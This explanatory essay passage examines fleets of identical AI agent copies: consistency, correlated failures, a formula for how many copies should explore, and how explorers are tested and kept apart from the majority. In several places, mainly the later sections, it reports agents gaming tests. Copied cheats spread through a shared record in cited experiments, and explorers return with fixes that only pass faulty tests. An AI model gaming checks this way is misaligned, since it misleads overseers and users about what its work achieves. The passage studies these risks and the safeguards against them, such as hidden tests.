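Copies that behave alike can also predict one another. An agent that needs another copy's notes can look where it would have put them itself. Two copies can write separate parts of a program and expect the parts to follow the same conventions without discussing them. But similarity is a problem when the copies should do different things. Without coordination, identical copies may all pick the same task, which is why Carlini's agents needed lock files.

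Users benefit from consistency as well. Two customers with the same problem get the same answer, one set of instructions works for everyone, and a single correction fixes every copy. The pooled records also stay easy to learn from.

March's second model shows the disadvantage of this reliability. Organisations compete to finish first, and each one's result is a random draw around its average. As the number of competitors grows, the spread of results matters more relative to the average. The same holds for copies when an operator keeps only the best attempt. For example, standardised copies might produce results with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while more varied copies average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

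| In 10,000 attempts | Standardised copies | Varied copies |
|---|---|---|
| Results above 4 | 0.3 | 13 |
| Results below −4 | 0.3 | 98 |

The varied copies are worse on average, but they produce about 40 times as many outstanding results and about 300 times as many disasters. An operator searching for a better algorithm can discard the disasters, but in a service each one affects a customer.

### Failing together

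Researchers call it *algorithmic monoculture* when many people or companies rely on the same algorithm. The classic worry is about decisions such as hiring. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, about one suitable applicant in ten billion is rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same screening model and it treats an applicant the same way each time, one in ten is rejected everywhere. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but with a shared model the errors all fall on the same people. Buying from ten different suppliers helps less than one might hope, because different models share many of their mistakes.

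Shared failures also happen all at once. Suppose 10,000 copies each fail on one day in a hundred, and a support team can fix 200 failures a day. If the copies fail independently, there are about 100 failures a day and the team copes. If a shared flaw makes them all fail on the same day, the team faces 10,000 failures and 9,800 go unrepaired that day, even though the total over a hundred days is about the same. Attackers also benefit, because an input that reliably fools one copy will probably fool the others.

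A flaw shared by 10,000 identical copies is easier to notice and repair than the 100 rarer flaws that might exist if the copies ran 100 different policies. Uniformity is therefore most dangerous where a single widespread failure would do irreversible harm before anyone could correct it.

In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread among agents whose underlying model never changed. Copies that never share notes can still fail together because they have the same weights, and a shared record can also cause them to fail together.

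### How many copies should explore?

A collective may not need many explorers to get most of the benefit of diversity. Suppose that *N* copies share a policy and *m* of them spend a round looking for a better way of doing something. Each explorer finds the improvement with probability *p*, independently of the rest. The improvement is worth *v* to every copy, and exploring costs *c* per explorer. The chance that all *m* explorers miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ, or about e^(−pm) when *p* is small, so the expected net gain is

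Nv × (1 − e^(−pm)) − cm

One more explorer adds about pNv × e^(−pm) to the expected benefit and costs *c*. The best number of explorers is the point at which the two are equal:

m = (1/p) × ln(pNv/c)

With *p* = 0.01 and *v* = *c*, a collective of 10,000 copies should send out about 460 explorers, or 4.6% of its members. A collective of a million should send out about 920, or 0.09%. The number grows slowly because the first few hundred explorers will almost certainly find the improvement. The chance that every explorer misses it is about 1% in the smaller collective and 0.01% in the larger one. With *v* = *c*, the best number of explorers depends heavily on how hard the improvement is to find.

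| Chance that one explorer succeeds | Explorers among 10,000 copies | Explorers among 1,000,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 920 |
| 0.1% | 2,300 | 6,900 |
| 0.01% | 0 | 46,000 |

In the last row, exploring isn't worthwhile for 10,000 copies, because even the first explorer gives up as much reward as it can expect to bring in. A larger collective can benefit from searching for rarer things, since more copies share the reward.

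The formula assumes that *p* is known, which is rarely true for an improvement nobody has found. It also assumes that the operator sends all the explorers at once. If the operator sent 100 at a time and stopped at the first success, the 1% search would need about 160 explorers on average, though it would take longer. Every copy must also be able to use the improvement, and it must stay useful long enough to be worth *v*. If conditions keep changing, as in March's simulation, the collective has to keep exploring.

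The most important assumption is that the explorers are independent. Suppose they tend to think alike, so that every 20 explorers amount to one distinct attempt. For 10,000 copies, the best number of explorers then rises from 460 to about 3,200, they succeed only 80% of the time, and the net gain falls by about half. If every 100 explorers amounted to one attempt, no number of explorers would produce a net gain.

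A shared blind spot is worse, because more explorers don't help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the improvement is something no copy of this model would try. The best number of explorers then drops to about 390, and the collective misses the improvement slightly more than half the time. Even if all 10,000 copies explored, they would miss it at least half the time. The operator would need explorers that run on a different model or follow methods the shared policy rules out.

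The formula also assumes that the operator can recognise an improvement. Explorers look for whatever scores well, including cheats that pass a faulty test. If 1% of explorers return with a real improvement and another 1% with something that only looks like one, half of the apparent improvements are false. Spreading a false one harms every copy.

### Separating the explorers from the majority

An operator who needs only a few hundred explorers can keep the other copies uniform. March's mixture of fast and slow learners supports this division, and SAPG's single leader with five followers is a small version of it. The majority serves users with a tested policy, while the explorers work in replicas of the environment where their failures do little harm. Users avoid most of the drawbacks of varied behavior, but the arrangement works only for tasks that the operator can reproduce safely.

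Tests of the majority reveal little about how the explorers will behave, because the explorers act differently from the majority. Testing 460 separate policies 3,000 times each would take about 1.4 million tests. If the explorers instead draw their behaviour at random from a single rule, 3,000 tests of random draws can put an upper bound on their average failure rate, but may still miss a rare, harmful draw. Restricting what explorers can reach usually takes less work, and means the operator doesn't have to trust each one.

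The majority's own tests can also go out of date. Once the majority adopts an explorer's discovery, its new policy is untested, and the operator has to run all 3,000 tests again, however many explorers took part in the search.

Reading the explorers' results can change how the majority acts, even without a change of policy. In Vaid's first experiment, a safety test of lone agents would have accurately measured their 7% cheating rate, but it would not have predicted the 94% rate among agents that had seen an accepted cheat. To be informative, such a test would have to give the copies the same kind of shared record they will have at work, including some bad entries.

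Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which the agents can't see and so can't write code to fit. For explorers, a find should therefore stay out of the common record until it has passed. Withdrawing it later is less effective. When the record noted that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalised the agent responsible, 68% of agents still copied it, down from 96%.
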